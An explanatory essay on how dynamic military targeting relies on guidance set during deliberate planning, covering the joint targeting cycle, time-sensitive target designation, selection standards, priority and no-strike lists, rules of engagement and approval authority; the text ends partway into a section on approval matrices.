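# How Dynamic Targeting Depends on Guidance Set During Deliberate Planning

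## How planned and fast-response targeting fit together

Targeting is the military work of choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means. Armed forces do this in two ways. In deliberate targeting, staffs develop targets, get them approved and assign forces to them through a planning cycle that takes days. Dynamic targeting handles targets found or selected too late for that cycle, using a shortened sequence of steps that may take only minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* gives a detailed public account of both in its September 2018 edition, which sets out US targeting doctrine for joint forces (those from more than one service under a single commander).

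Suppose a surveillance aircraft spots a mobile missile launcher, a truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile. The launcher's crew may fire and drive off within minutes, which leaves no time to debate whether launchers are worth attacking. The commander settled that days or weeks earlier by placing launchers near the top of the priorities. The staff also worked out which weapons destroy them, and planners kept aircraft ready to attack them. The people on duty still have to determine whether the object is a launcher, exactly where it is and who else is nearby, and then decide whether to attack.

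The commander's decision about launchers in general is a category-level judgment, while the decision about a particular truck on a particular road is an instance-level judgment. Advance guidance here means the criteria, priorities, risk limits, authority to approve attacks and rules of engagement that commanders settle before a target appears. Rules of engagement are orders stating when, against whom and with what limits a force may use violence. Engagement-time judgment covers what people must still decide after finding a particular target.

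### The six phases of the joint targeting cycle

Planned attacks come from what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the joint targeting cycle. Staffs repeat its six phases throughout a campaign and often run them in parallel.

In phase one, before anyone has seen the launcher, the commander sets objectives and issues targeting guidance that decides much of what will happen to it. The guidance covers the priorities among targets, the criteria for finding and identifying them, the actions subordinates may take against them, and any delegated authority to validate targets. It also sets the criteria for time-sensitive targets, which are dangerous or fleeting targets that the commander designates for immediate response.

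In phase two, target development, analysts start from a whole system and work down to its parts. A ballistic missile force, in the Joint Chiefs' example, might consist of launchers, resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores, deployment areas and the roads that serve them. Analysts keep a folder on each candidate target, and intelligence agencies may vet those with a high risk of misidentification. A board then validates the candidates by checking them against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Those that pass go on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if some restriction applies. The staff draws on both lists to prepare a prioritized list for the commander to approve. Hospitals, embassies and other protected places are not targets and go on a separate no-strike list.

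In phase three, planners match weapons to targets. They calculate how much of a given weapon would produce the desired effect and estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that each estimate is specific to a particular pairing of force and target under particular conditions, and that fairly small variations can make it unreliable. The warning concerns planned attacks, but it is at least as relevant when someone wants to apply an estimate made for launchers in general to a launcher beside a farmhouse.

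In phase four, the commander approves, changes or rejects the draft list, and the components (the air, land, maritime and special operations parts of the force) assign units and issue orders. In phase five, execution, units plan their missions in detail and carry them out as the situation changes. Phase six, combat assessment, measures what the attacks achieved and informs the next round of targeting.

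A second route exists because all this takes so long. Air forces work from an air tasking order, which sets out what units will fly and attack over a set period, usually 24 hours. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before the May 2026 revision, staffs need 72 to 96 hours to build one. About five orders are therefore in progress at any time: one under assessment, one in execution and three at different stages of preparation. If an aircraft detects a launcher this morning, the detection comes three days too late for today's order.

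### From find to assess

The launcher instead goes through six steps, which officers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps take place during phase five of the larger cycle, after the first four phases are complete.

The find step relies on the commander's guidance and priorities for dynamic targeting, an analysis of where targets are likely to appear, and a plan for collecting intelligence there. The U.S. Air Force tells commanders not to task sensors without some idea of what they may detect. When a sensor detects something that meets enough of the criteria, the staff treats it as an "emerging target" and decides how to handle it. It may match an attack that planners have already prepared, require dynamic targeting, be able to wait for the deliberate process, or need further observation. If it turns out not to be a target, the staff discards it or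 puts it on the no-strike list. The step produces a potential target for further work.

The staff next fixes the potential target by turning more sensors on it. This should produce a location accurate enough for a weapon, an estimate of how long the target will remain open to attack, and positive identification, which means establishing with the required certainty that the object is the valid target the staff believes it to be. The staff then tracks the target, keeping it under observation until the effect of the attack is known. If the sensors lose a launcher behind a ridge, for example, the staff has to fix it again and perhaps find it again.

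Most of the decisions are made in the fourth step, itself called "target". The staff works from the identified target, its priority, information on which aircraft and weapons are available, and a set of restrictions: the rules of engagement, the law of war, guidance on civilian harm, the no-strike and restricted lists, and the boundaries between components' areas. They validate the target, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage, clear friendly forces from the area and weigh the risks. The step ends when whoever holds the approval authority decides to attack, a decision that must be in line with the commander's guidance. This step can be the longest of the six, though staffs save time by starting parts of it while they are still fixing and tracking the target.

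Engagement begins with that approval and the chosen option. The crew must receive and understand the order, and checks on the target's identity continue up to the attack in case something changes. Assessment then gives a first estimate of the damage. It is usually too limited to justify a second strike, although commanders may authorize one after a confirmed miss.

One aircraft can sometimes carry out nearly all of these steps. If an armed drone detects and identifies a target with its own sensors, the first two steps happen almost at once, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect coordination and approval to take much less time. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a seven-step version that adds "exploit" before "assess".

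Much of what goes into the find and target steps, including the priorities, criteria, lists and rules, is set in phases one to four. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that those phases produce the commander's guidance for all targeting, deliberate or dynamic. The U.S. Air Force goes further, saying that dynamic targeting is different in the timing of its steps "but not different in the substance of the steps". Staffs do have the same things to check, but this overstates how thoroughly they can check them. The same publication says that staffs working fast may give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack, and may have to use whatever munition a diverted aircraft is carrying. The Joint Chiefs likewise hold both kinds of targeting to the same general standard of intelligence work, but accept that people may know a fast target in less detail when they strike it.

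### Four types of target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targets into four types. Deliberate targeting covers scheduled and on-call targets, and dynamic targeting covers unscheduled and unanticipated ones. It is more useful to read the four types as a scale of how much people had settled beforehand than as two separate pairs.

| Type | What planners knew | What they had settled | What remains when the target appears |
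|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | The target exists | The action and its time | Confirming that the earlier decisions still hold |
| On-call | The target exists, but not when it will be open to attack | The action, without a time | Locating it, confirming it and launching the planned action |
| Unscheduled | The target exists and is on a target list | Its validity as a target, but no attack in the current cycle | Whether to attack now, with what, and at the cost of which other mission |
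| Unanticipated | Nothing, or they did not expect it there | General guidance only | Whether it is a target at all, and everything after that |

Dynamic targeting can involve targets that planners have already considered. For on-call targets, planners prepare the attack through the deliberate process, and crews normally carry it out through the dynamic one. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a building that analysts watch for days. It becomes a target only when a certain person or piece of equipment arrives, and a mission is already standing by. Planners may also have considered an unscheduled target but left it off the prioritized list because they had too few aircraft or did not expect to be able to reach it in time, and then the situation changed.

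Dynamic targeting can apply to fixed targets. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to pair deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones. Its example is a bridge that ground forces want destroyed at a set time to trap an enemy column. If the column moves faster than expected, destroying the bridge becomes urgent.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reprint a military journal's account of a strike in Afghanistan in which a quick attack followed lengthy preparation. A US-led task force had chosen a target in the Sami Ghar mountains for a lethal attack. It assigned intelligence assets to establish a pattern of movement, broadcast radio warnings telling friendly civilians to stay away from the area, and drafted press releases in advance. Intelligence sources picked up the target near a remote village on the night of 16 September 2003. Imagery assets were used to assess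 the likely collateral damage under the command's standing requirements, an AC-130 gunship identified the target, and its crew received clearance to fire. The task force counted eight enemy dead, but this is the military's own account of a success, and it offers no independent check on who died.

Unanticipated targets are the most difficult type. The Joint Chiefs expect all other types to come from deliberate targeting, but an unanticipated target has no folder, is not on a target list, and has not been validated by a board. The people on duty must do in minutes what analysts, planners and lawyers would otherwise have done over days. They still have the commander's priorities and rules, but the rules were written for the kinds of target that somebody foresaw. A new target may fit none of those kinds, or may seem to fit one but not quite match it. The Joint Chiefs' remedy is for the commander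 to explain how much risk is acceptable, clearly enough for officers on the scene to act on the intent. Officers must then extend the commander's judgment to a case the commander never considered.

The launcher falls somewhere in the middle of the scale, because a target can be "known" in two senses. Planners know a headquarters building as an individual object with coordinates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe time-sensitive targets such as mobile ballistic missiles as "normally known but not located", which usually means that planners know the enemy has such launchers, what they look like and how the enemy uses them. Planners have judged this type of target, but they could not have judged the particular launcher on the road because they had never seen it. Two on-call targets can therefore have equally complete plans even though one plan rests on a decision about a particular object and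 the other on a decision about a type.

NATO uses the term "combat engagement" for action against an adversary, outside self-defence, when there is no time for either deliberate or dynamic targeting. Rules of engagement and the law still apply, but most of the rest of the targeting process does not.

### How deciding early became doctrine

In 1997 the four US services published a common manual on procedures for what they then called time-critical targets. The U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting* (2002) covered such targets, including loaded missile launchers, for commanders whose targets crossed the boundaries between services. The handbook supplemented doctrine and had no authority of its own, but it stressed that the commander's guidance on these targets might be "one of the most critical decisions of the entire joint operation". Under its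 scheme, commanders named such targets as priorities in the first phase of the targeting cycle, and the later phases supplied the sensors, attack options and aircraft.

In 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command divided targets into "planned" and "immediate". It called one kind of immediate target "unplanned", although this kind included targets that planners knew existed but had not located or selected in time. By 2018 the joint term was "unscheduled", which is more accurate. The U.S. Air Force, however, was still describing dynamic targets as "unplanned and unanticipated", in a publication that also requires extensive prior planning for them.

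The joint targeting publication of January 2002 covered time-sensitive targets in an appendix. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013), which replaced the 2007 edition, moved the discussion from the appendices into the main chapters. The stated reason was readability, so the move is weak evidence of a change in thinking, but it did present fast targeting to commanders as part of the ordinary cycle. The 2018 edition states that success against time-sensitive targets depends on "performing as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance".

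That edition is probably no longer current. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announced a new version of the service's targeting doctrine, approved on 1 May 2026. The new version incorporates updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions. It also adds requirements on reducing civilian harm and stresses that dynamic targeting is a process, not a type of mission. These changes suggest that there is a joint edition later than 2018. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* chart of March 2025 includes the joint targeting publication but gives no edition date, and readers need a military access card to open the current texts. The public 2018 edition may therefore differ from the one in force, certainly in its definitions. The British government's page for NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* (2017), last updated in November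 2021, lists Edition B, dated that month.

### Control over the later strike

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever its speed, and three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to spare civilians, including verifying that the target is what they think it is.

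A place on a target list does not settle these matters. NATO says that calling something a target does not mean that forces may lawfully engage it, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement. In the launcher example, a commander can decide a week ahead that vehicles of this type are military objectives, but cannot know that early whether a school bus will be passing at the time of the strike.

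The doctrine treats early decisions mainly as a way to save time, and on that ground it is hard to fault. It is unclear whether they also give the commander control over later strikes. A commander who has set the criteria, limits and approval authority may reasonably claim to have controlled the strike that follows, even without taking part in it. The contrary view is that the commander controlled only a class of strikes, and that whoever approved a particular strike, with whatever information was available, controlled that one. It is also unclear how much of the commander's control remains when the target differs from the one the commander had in mind.

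## Target criteria and priorities set in advance

Commanders must describe in advance any target that will appear when they are not watching. The description determines how much the people on duty must work out for themselves, and the target's priority determines which other tasks they may set aside to attack it. Descriptions of time-sensitive targets matter most because the people on duty can divert sensors and aircraft from almost any other task to pursue these targets.

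### Designating time-sensitive targets

Component commanders nominate candidates for this status. The joint force commander chooses among them, ranks them and publishes the list in the operation order, then amends it through shorter "fragmentary" orders during the campaign. In 2002 U.S. Joint Forces Command advised commanders to list only targets that require immediate action, leaving off those that are only highly mobile or lucrative. It also advised making the guidance broad enough for staffs to designate a new type of target quickly. These aims conflict, because narrow wording keeps aircraft from pursuing every mobile target but also excludes enemy weapons that nobody anticipated.

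In NATO operations the commander has less freedom to choose time-sensitive targets. Each must belong to a "target set", such as missiles or air defence forces, that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, has approved. If a threat emerges outside the approved sets, the commander must get the Council's approval through the Supreme Allied Commander Europe before designating it.

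US doctrine has become stricter about who may designate a target as time-sensitive. U.S. Joint Forces Command gave the task to both joint and component commanders in 2002, but by 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed only the joint force commander to validate a target, or a set of targets, as time-sensitive. They want the person who validates such a target to have assessed and accepted the extra risk of a hurried attack, which leaves less time to find out who is nearby. The commander may decide beforehand to accept that risk for certain targets wherever they appear in the area of operations. The Joint Chiefs give the examples of a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force and a hunted enemy leader whose location has just become known.

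There is also a practical reason for the joint force commander to designate time-sensitive targets. The designation lets staffs divert forces from any component, and a component commander commands only one component's forces. The U.S. Army field manual *Army Targeting* (2023) limits time-sensitive targets to a very small number because each one ties up assets and may disrupt operations already under way.

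Component-critical targets are the next level down. In the US system, these are generally targets that a component commander nominated as time-sensitive but the joint force commander turned down. Suppose the land commander is worried about rocket launchers shelling one brigade, while the joint force commander is focused on ballistic missiles aimed at cities. The land commander can still treat the rocket launchers as critical and attack them quickly with army artillery. If the attack needs aircraft from the air component, the land commander has to request them. The U.S. Army wants these targets to have the highest priority possible, just below the joint commander's own list, and the Joint Chiefs expect components to settle their relative priorities beforehand at a coordination board. In NATO's similar system, the component commander approves the target and directs the immediate response.

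### Category and instance in a sample order

When a commander designates a type of target as urgent, someone must still judge whether a particular object is of that type. Either judgment can be wrong while the other is right. A crew may correctly identify a launcher when the commander has ranked launchers too high, or the commander may rank launchers sensibly but the crew may destroy a fuel truck after mistaking it for one.

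U.S. Joint Forces Command's 2002 handbook contains a sample order that shows how much the second judgment can vary. An imaginary joint force has to protect a host nation's leaders and keep nearby sea lanes open against an adversary that has threatened to use weapons of mass destruction. The commander designates three kinds of time-sensitive target:

- vessels, military or civilian, "in the act of laying mines";
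- the adversary's unconventional warfare and special operations forces;
- the adversary's weapons systems "capable of engaging the host nation's capital".

The order calls for quick identification and engagement, and adds that the commander wants these targets destroyed.

Vessels qualify as targets by their behavior. Because the order covers civilian craft, the observer can't identify a target by ship type alone and has to judge what the crew is doing at that moment. A vessel's status can also change within minutes. A ship that carried no mines in the morning may be laying them that night, and once it has finished it is no longer "in the act".

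Enemy special forces qualify as targets by status, meaning that they belong to a certain organization, whatever they are doing at the time. The watcher has to find out who they are, and a camera may not show this. Four armed men in a pickup truck could be enemy commandos, local police or the host nation's own soldiers. Special forces may well turn up behind friendly lines, where U.S. Joint Forces Command was particularly concerned about quick attacks because nobody can be sure where all the soldiers and civilians are.

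Some weapons qualify as targets because they can reach the capital. Staffs can do much of the work of identifying them in advance by listing the enemy's missiles, looking up their ranges and drawing a circle around the city for each. The watcher then has to identify the weapon and plot its position. But "capable of engaging" could mean capable now or capable after moving or loading. Suppose a missile has a range of 300 kilometres and its launcher is parked 340 kilometres from the capital. The launcher cannot hit the city from there, but it could after an hour's drive. Similarly, an empty launcher cannot fire until it is loaded. NATO's sample list of time-sensitive targets is more precise on both points. It specifies *loaded* Scud launchers, to be engaged immediately if they are within range of NATO's forces or key infrastructure.

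Of the three criteria, capability requires the least judgment from the watcher, because a staff can reduce most of it to features that a sensor can check. For the same reason, it is the easiest to turn into a stored description for a machine. Behavior requires the most judgment, because the relevant facts do not exist until the vessel acts. A commander who issues all three criteria in one order therefore delegates quite different amounts of judgment with each.

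The sample order also gives less detail than the handbook advises. U.S. Joint Forces Command wanted commanders to make clear, where needed, how much risk to friendly forces and noncombatants was acceptable. The sample does not set an acceptable level of risk or explicitly rank the three kinds. Someone working only from the sample would know what the commander wanted destroyed but very little about how certain to be before attacking. It is only an illustration, however, and a real order would probably have annexes.

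### A boat lowering objects into the water

In an invented case under that order, a drone crew at dusk sees a wooden fishing boat moving slowly across the sea lane. Every few minutes, two men lower a dark, rounded object over the stern. They may be laying mines, setting crab pots or dumping scrap.

The order already establishes that the boat's civilian appearance does not exempt it, that minelaying is serious enough to interrupt other missions, and that the commander wants the boat destroyed if the objects are mines. It does not help the drone crew tell a mine from a crab pot. Fishermen usually mark their pots with buoys to find them again, and they have little reason to set them in the middle of a shipping channel. It would also help to know which port the boat left and whether other boats nearby are doing the same thing. These signs only shift the odds, since a minelayer can attach buoys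 too.

The odds also depend on how common minelaying is in those waters. Suppose that 200 boats lower objects into this stretch of sea in a week, and that two are laying mines while the rest are fishing. If the drone crew recognizes minelaying 90 percent of the time and mistakes fishing for it 5 percent of the time, it will flag on average 1.8 of the two minelayers and 9.9 of the 198 fishing boats. Only about 15 percent of the boats it flags will be laying mines. If minelayers made up half the traffic, that figure would be about 95 percent for the same crew. A commander writing the order weeks earlier could not have known which situation the crew would face.

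Each minute spent waiting for better evidence may let the boat lay another mine, and the opportunity to engage it may pass. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the term "identifiable time" for the period in which observers can recognize a target as a threat before it becomes indistinguishable from its surroundings. Once the last object is overboard, this boat looks like any other. On a literal reading, the designation also lapses at that moment, even if the boat is going back for a second load.

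The objects might instead be listening devices for tracking warships, in which case the boat would be working for the enemy but not laying mines. It might still be a lawful target under the rules of engagement, but the drone crew could not apply the priority that the order gives to minelayers. Under the 2018 doctrine, only the joint force commander could extend that priority to the boat.

Even if the objects are mines, destroying the boat may be the wrong response. The commander's purpose is to keep the sea lane open, and a strike would leave the mines in place and probably kill the people who know where they are. If a patrol vessel is nearby, it may be better to stop the boat, question the men and close the lane until minesweepers arrive. Whoever decides has to weigh the effect stated in the order against the order's purpose.

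A commander could address some of these problems in advance by specifying the evidence required, such as a mine identified on two separate sensors or intelligence connecting the boat to a mine depot. That would reduce the drone crew's discretion and make mistakes easier to trace. It would also let some minelayers escape, and someone would still have to decide whether the shape on the screen was a mine.

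### Target selection standards

Armies write down evidence requirements, called target selection standards, for the things they can measure. Staffs use them to sort reports of enemy activity. In the U.S. Army, a report that is accurate and recent enough describes a "target", ready for engagement. A report that falls short of the standards describes a "suspected target", which someone must confirm before an attack. The staff who coordinate artillery and other fires develop the standards with the intelligence section, and intelligence analysts apply them as reports arrive.

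The U.S. Army's manual includes a sample table, from which these rows come:

| Kind of target | Report no older than | Location accurate to within | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor air defence missile system | 15 minutes | 200 metres | Battery |
| Heavy multiple rocket launcher | 30 minutes | 100 metres | Battalion |
| Drone ground control station | 1 hour | 100 metres | Individual |
| Ammunition holding point | 6 hours | 200 metres | None given |
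| Printing facility | 2 hours | 50 metres | Individual |
| Internet access point | 10 minutes | 50 metres | Individual |

The time limits reflect how soon the target is likely to move. Analysts compare the age of a report with the target's "dwell time", which is how long the enemy's doctrine suggests it will stay in one place. An ammunition point takes hours to pack up, while a Tor system can drive away. At 30 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers 200 metres in 24 seconds and 7.5 kilometres in 15 minutes, so even an accurate position is useless once the vehicle has left. When a report is older than the dwell time, the U.S. Army requires verification even if the source is reliable. But dwell time is a judgment about how the enemy usually handles a category of target. If Tor crews learn to move every ten minutes, a 14-minute-old report will still pass the test, and the missile will miss because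 the system has moved.

The accuracy limits depend on the weapon. In the U.S. Army's example, attacking an enemy artillery battery with cannon requires a location accurate to within 150 metres, while attack aircraft need only 1 kilometre, presumably because the aircrew can search for the battery when they arrive. A report accurate to 500 metres would make the battery a target for the aircraft but only a suspected target for the guns. NATO also uses the standards to work out how accurate and timely its sensors need to be.

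The sample has no column for how certain the identification of an object must be. Analysts do weigh the reliability of the source, and the U.S. Army notes that some situations require positive identification before anyone approves an attack, but it sets no general level of certainty. NATO's sample list has a column for positive identification, but its entries show only which staff branches must contribute, intelligence alone in some rows and intelligence with operations in others, not how certain they must be.

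This gap matters most for objects that civilians also use, because the standards protect well against striking the wrong location but much less against misidentifying what is there. Analysts could locate a printing shop to within 50 metres in under two hours, and so meet the time and accuracy limits in its row, without knowing whether the enemy had ever printed anything there. The fishing boat would meet its limits even more easily. A drone overhead can provide a position that is seconds old and accurate to a few metres, but the drone's crew still does not know what is going over the boat's stern.

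### Priority lists

Commanders also set target priorities in advance. Analysts first identify high-value targets, which the enemy commander needs to succeed. The staff then selects from these the high-payoff targets, whose loss would contribute significantly to the success of its own side's plan. For example, a coastal radar that the enemy depends on heavily has high value but low payoff if it has no bearing on a planned inland attack.

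The U.S. Army ranks high-payoff targets separately for each phase of an operation. Its sample list puts air defence missiles and their radars first, and rocket launchers, artillery and the radars that locate opposing guns second. Drone control stations and scouts come third, helicopters and airfields fourth, and fuel, ammunition and maintenance last.

A ranking takes effect when two targets require the same aircraft. NATO's sample list marks each time-sensitive target with one of two codes. "Immediate" means the target takes precedence over all planned targets. The other code means forces should attack as soon as possible without affecting priority targets on the joint list. Suppose two aircraft are on their way to bomb a bridge that is one of those priority targets, and a sensor finds a loaded Scud launcher within range of NATO troops. The launcher is "immediate", so the staff diverts the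 aircraft. If the sensor had found an enemy political leader instead, the aircraft would continue to the bridge, because leaders have the lower code.

The same logic applies to sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff generally give time-sensitive targets priority for the sensors that keep targets under observation, which may leave something else unwatched. To limit the disruption, U.S. Joint Forces Command suggested identifying in advance the aircraft that staffs were most likely to divert.

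Ranking kinds of target in advance spares the staff an argument when there is little time for one, but the ranking doesn't account for the circumstances of a particular case. Tonight may be the last chance to hit the bridge, while another unit may be able to reach the launcher in ten minutes. The staff on duty still has to notice such differences. A ranking is also less useful if too many kinds of target are at the top. NATO tells commanders to limit the number of time-sensitive categories for this reason, and the U.S. Army warns that too many priorities will dilute both the search for targets and the attacks on them.

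Priority differs from sequence, the order in which forces attack targets. A missile depot may be the most important target in a campaign, yet aircraft may have to destroy a minor radar first to reach it safely. The Joint Chiefs want plans to give guidance on both, and warn that forces might not engage targets in the order listed. The U.S. Army's manual allows staffs to arrange targets within a group by value, importance or order of appearance, so an officer reading a list needs to know which method the staff used. An officer who mistakes a sequence for a ranking might divert aircraft from the depot to the radar after the radar has ceased to matter.

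A place on the joint list does not guarantee an attack. The list often contains more targets than the force can reach in the period, so planners draw a "cut line" below those they expect to engage. The Joint Chiefs describe the line as an estimate of resources. Time-sensitive targets and changing priorities may draw aircraft away from targets above the line, and forces may still attack some targets below it.

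Rankings go out of date because a target's importance depends on what both sides are doing. In U.S. Joint Forces Command's example, a bridge that nobody had planned to attack becomes time-sensitive when enemy armor is about to cross it for a counterattack. Once the tanks are across, destroying the bridge may achieve little, and friendly troops may want to use it later. The enemy can also find substitutes for what it loses, so the U.S. Army has analysts consider how the enemy would respond to each loss and record how each target's value changes from phase to phase.

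These predictions cover only the changes that somebody foresaw. In the sample order, the third designation protects the host nation's capital. If the government moved to another city, staffs following the order would keep diverting aircraft to missiles aimed at the old capital and give no special priority to missiles that could reach only the new one. U.S. Joint Forces Command recommended periodic reviews, but if these are held every few days, an obsolete ranking can stay in force for most of the time between them. Deleting entries also needs care. The Joint Chiefs warn that removing one seemingly isolated target may make a whole list ineffective, because the planned effect depended on hitting the targets together.

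### No-strike and restricted lists

Commanders also decide in advance what forces may not attack, or may attack only under certain conditions. These decisions are often about individual places or objects. A no-strike list can name a particular hospital and its address, because the building doesn't move. The person on duty then has to check a location against the list, which is much easier than deciding what a boat is doing.

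Objects are on the no-strike list because international law protects them or because commanders or governments have chosen to spare them for policy reasons. Legal protection does not depend on being listed, so a clinic that opened last week is as protected as one that planners recorded a year ago, but an embassy's garage that a government spared as a courtesy may have no protection apart from its entry. The Joint Chiefs call for continuous updates to the list, but a building's absence from it does not necessarily mean that the building is open to attack.

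Restrictions on a target might rule out daytime strikes or cluster munitions, or require coordination with a particular agency first. The Joint Chiefs give the example of remote cell phone towers that the enemy uses, where disabling them might also cut off the attacker's own calls. Forces may exceed a restriction only with the agreement of the headquarters that imposed it. NATO requires each entry on the restricted list to specify how the restriction works, how long it lasts and who may lift it. These details matter in a fast engagement because an officer may have only a few minutes to find the right person to ask.

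Both lists bind subordinates in a way that a priority list does not. Staffs should prefer a high-ranked target but may still find a reason to leave it alone, whereas they must hold fire on an object on the no-strike list until someone has established that its protection no longer applies. Under NATO's procedure, if the Council or the Supreme Allied Commander Europe put the object on the list, its removal needs approval, as the Supreme Allied Commander directs, before forces engage it, except in lawful self-defence.

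Allies disagree about when protection ends. For NATO, an object loses protection only once its original protected function has stopped. Forces may be able to attack an empty hospital that the enemy has turned into a command post. But if doctors are still treating patients in the building, it keeps its protected status and NATO classes it as dual-use. The United States entered a formal reservation to this passage. In its view, an object either is a military objective or is not, and military use removes the protected status even if the original function continues. Otherwise, it argues, an enemy could shield a command post by putting it in a working hospital. Two officers from allied countries could therefore agree on every fact about a building and disagree about whether its entry on the list still protects it.

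No-strike lists also go out of date, and can then include sites that no longer need protection and omit sites that do. If the staff of a listed hospital move their patients to a school across town, the list may still include the empty building but have no entry for the school as a hospital. An officer who checks the list correctly would find nothing to stop a strike on the school.

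## Rules of engagement and approval matrices

Before a crew can strike a target, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement must both permit the attack, and a person with the right authority must approve it. If any of these requirements is unmet, the crew must hold fire, even if it has found a loaded launcher, checked the no-strike list and confirmed that no other target ranks higher. It helps to distinguish the three requirements, which people often call "the rules of engagement" collectively, because a government can change who approves strikes without changing what the law or the rules allow.

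### Law, rules and authority

Rules of engagement must always comply with the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch pointed out in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), so commanders can use them to narrow what the law permits but never to widen it. For example, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual lets policymakers set a higher standard for identifying targets than the law does, to reduce the risk to civilians, according to passages that the New York Times reporter Charlie Savage quotes in *Pete Hegseth boasts of 'maximum' engagement from US in Iran*. If a commander drops that higher standard, the legal duty to verify targets remains, even though the rules are looser.

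The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) describes rules of engagement as a framework that combines national policy, the needs of the mission and the law. A government might forbid strikes near a border to keep a neighbor out of the war, and a commander might spare a lawful target such as a bridge because friendly troops will need it next week. The rules matter most when a unit cannot reach its superiors to ask what it may do.

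In the US system, the defense secretary approves the standing rules and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders at every level then issue rules for their own missions, with advice from military lawyers. These rules must comply with the law and with the rules set at higher levels.

Whether a strike is lawful is separate from whether the person ordering it has the authority to approve it. A captain who orders a strike on a launcher without that authority has disobeyed orders, even if the strike is lawful. Authority also does not make a strike lawful, so a general who approves an attack on a working hospital that the enemy is not using has broken the law.

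### Hostile status, hostile acts and self-defence

Rules of engagement permit force on several grounds, and which ground applies affects how far up the chain of command a request for approval must go.

One ground for attack is declared hostile status. Once an appropriate authority declares an enemy force hostile, US troops may attack its members without waiting for a threatening act. They may attack a launcher crew asleep in its cab, for example, but the people on duty must first establish that the crew belongs to the declared force and that the strike meets the other rules. Approval is comparatively easy to delegate because a senior official has already made the most consequential judgment for the whole force.

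Without a declaration, forces may still be able to attack people for committing a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or showing hostile intent (the threat of an imminent one). A commander could, for example, permit attacks on any vessel laying mines, even when no friendly ship is nearby. The approver then depends on someone's interpretation of behavior, which is a good reason to keep approval at a headquarters with more sensors and a lawyer available.

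Staffs try to make such judgments easier by listing signs that an observer can check from a distance. The student guide of the Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains US targeting staff, gives an example for nonlethal action during a peace operation. A crowd might count as hostile if it has more than 25 people, carries sticks or other weapons, and has leaders directing it by radio or phone. A peaceful march could also meet this description if its marshals had phones and its members carried placards on heavy poles.

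Self-defence and a planned response to hostile acts have the same trigger in the US standing rules, so people confuse them. Self-defence differs because unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units. If the launcher's crew fires a machine gun at a patrol, the patrol leader can fire back without consulting a matrix. A strike on the launcher an hour later, when it has driven off and no longer threatens anyone, needs ordinary approval.

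In US operations in Africa, the justification for a strike can affect who must approve it. According to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, US Africa Command divides its airstrikes into deliberate and defensive ones. Under the Biden administration, the Joint Staff and the executive branch vetted deliberate strikes. The regional command could typically authorize a defensive strike itself, when US forces or designated partner forces were in imminent danger. A strike on the same group of fighters might therefore need approval from Washington while they were camped in a valley, but only from the regional headquarters once they advanced on partner troops. This is sensible when the danger is real, but it also gives officers a reason to describe a strike as defensive. It also means that the definition of "imminent" partly determines who approves a strike.

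### Target engagement authority

Target engagement authority is the power to approve an attack on a given target, and officers also use the term for the person who holds it. A senior commander can delegate it in advance. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, defines pre-delegated authority as discretion given beforehand to a commander on the spot to use their forces within predefined rules. The commentary contrasts this with Operation Midnight Hammer, the US attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Planners had scripted that attack centrally, so crews had few substantive choices about targets or weapons.

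Approving an operation is different from approving each target in it. On 27 February 2026, President Trump gave the final order for the war on Iran, saying "Operation Epic Fury is approved", according to the transcript in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. (The Trump administration uses that name for the Defense Department.) Forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. No president could review each strike at that rate, so other people must have approved the targets beforehand or had the authority to approve them that day.

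Delegation can leave it unclear who answers for a decision. On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat that the government said was carrying drugs from Venezuela, then attacked again and killed the survivors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he had watched only the first strike live and that Admiral Frank Bradley had made the later decision, "which he had the complete authority to do", according to Michigan Public (2025). The White House said Hegseth had authorized Bradley to conduct the strikes, Baird Maritime reported. Two officials quoted in The Nightly's *Hegseth ordered a lethal attack but not the killing of survivors* said the written order did not cover what to do about survivors. The Washington Post's sources described a spoken order to kill everyone, but Trump said Hegseth denied giving it.

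A speaker commenting on the case in ChinaTalk's *Second Breakfast* argued that a target engagement authority who states such an intent has approved whatever follows, although the commanders below keep their own legal and moral responsibility. That seems right if the Post's sources are right. If the officials are right, Hegseth approved the attack without giving guidance on its hardest decision and left Bradley to make it alone.

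### The time-sensitive targeting decision matrix

Staffs list who may approve what in a table, called an approval matrix, so that they don't have to work it out while a target is escaping. The matrices in use are mostly secret. The main US manual on the subject, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, so the public matrices are samples from training and doctrine. These samples are good evidence of which questions commanders answer in advance, but not of how they answer them.

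The Joint Targeting School's guide describes a matrix for time-sensitive targets with five columns.

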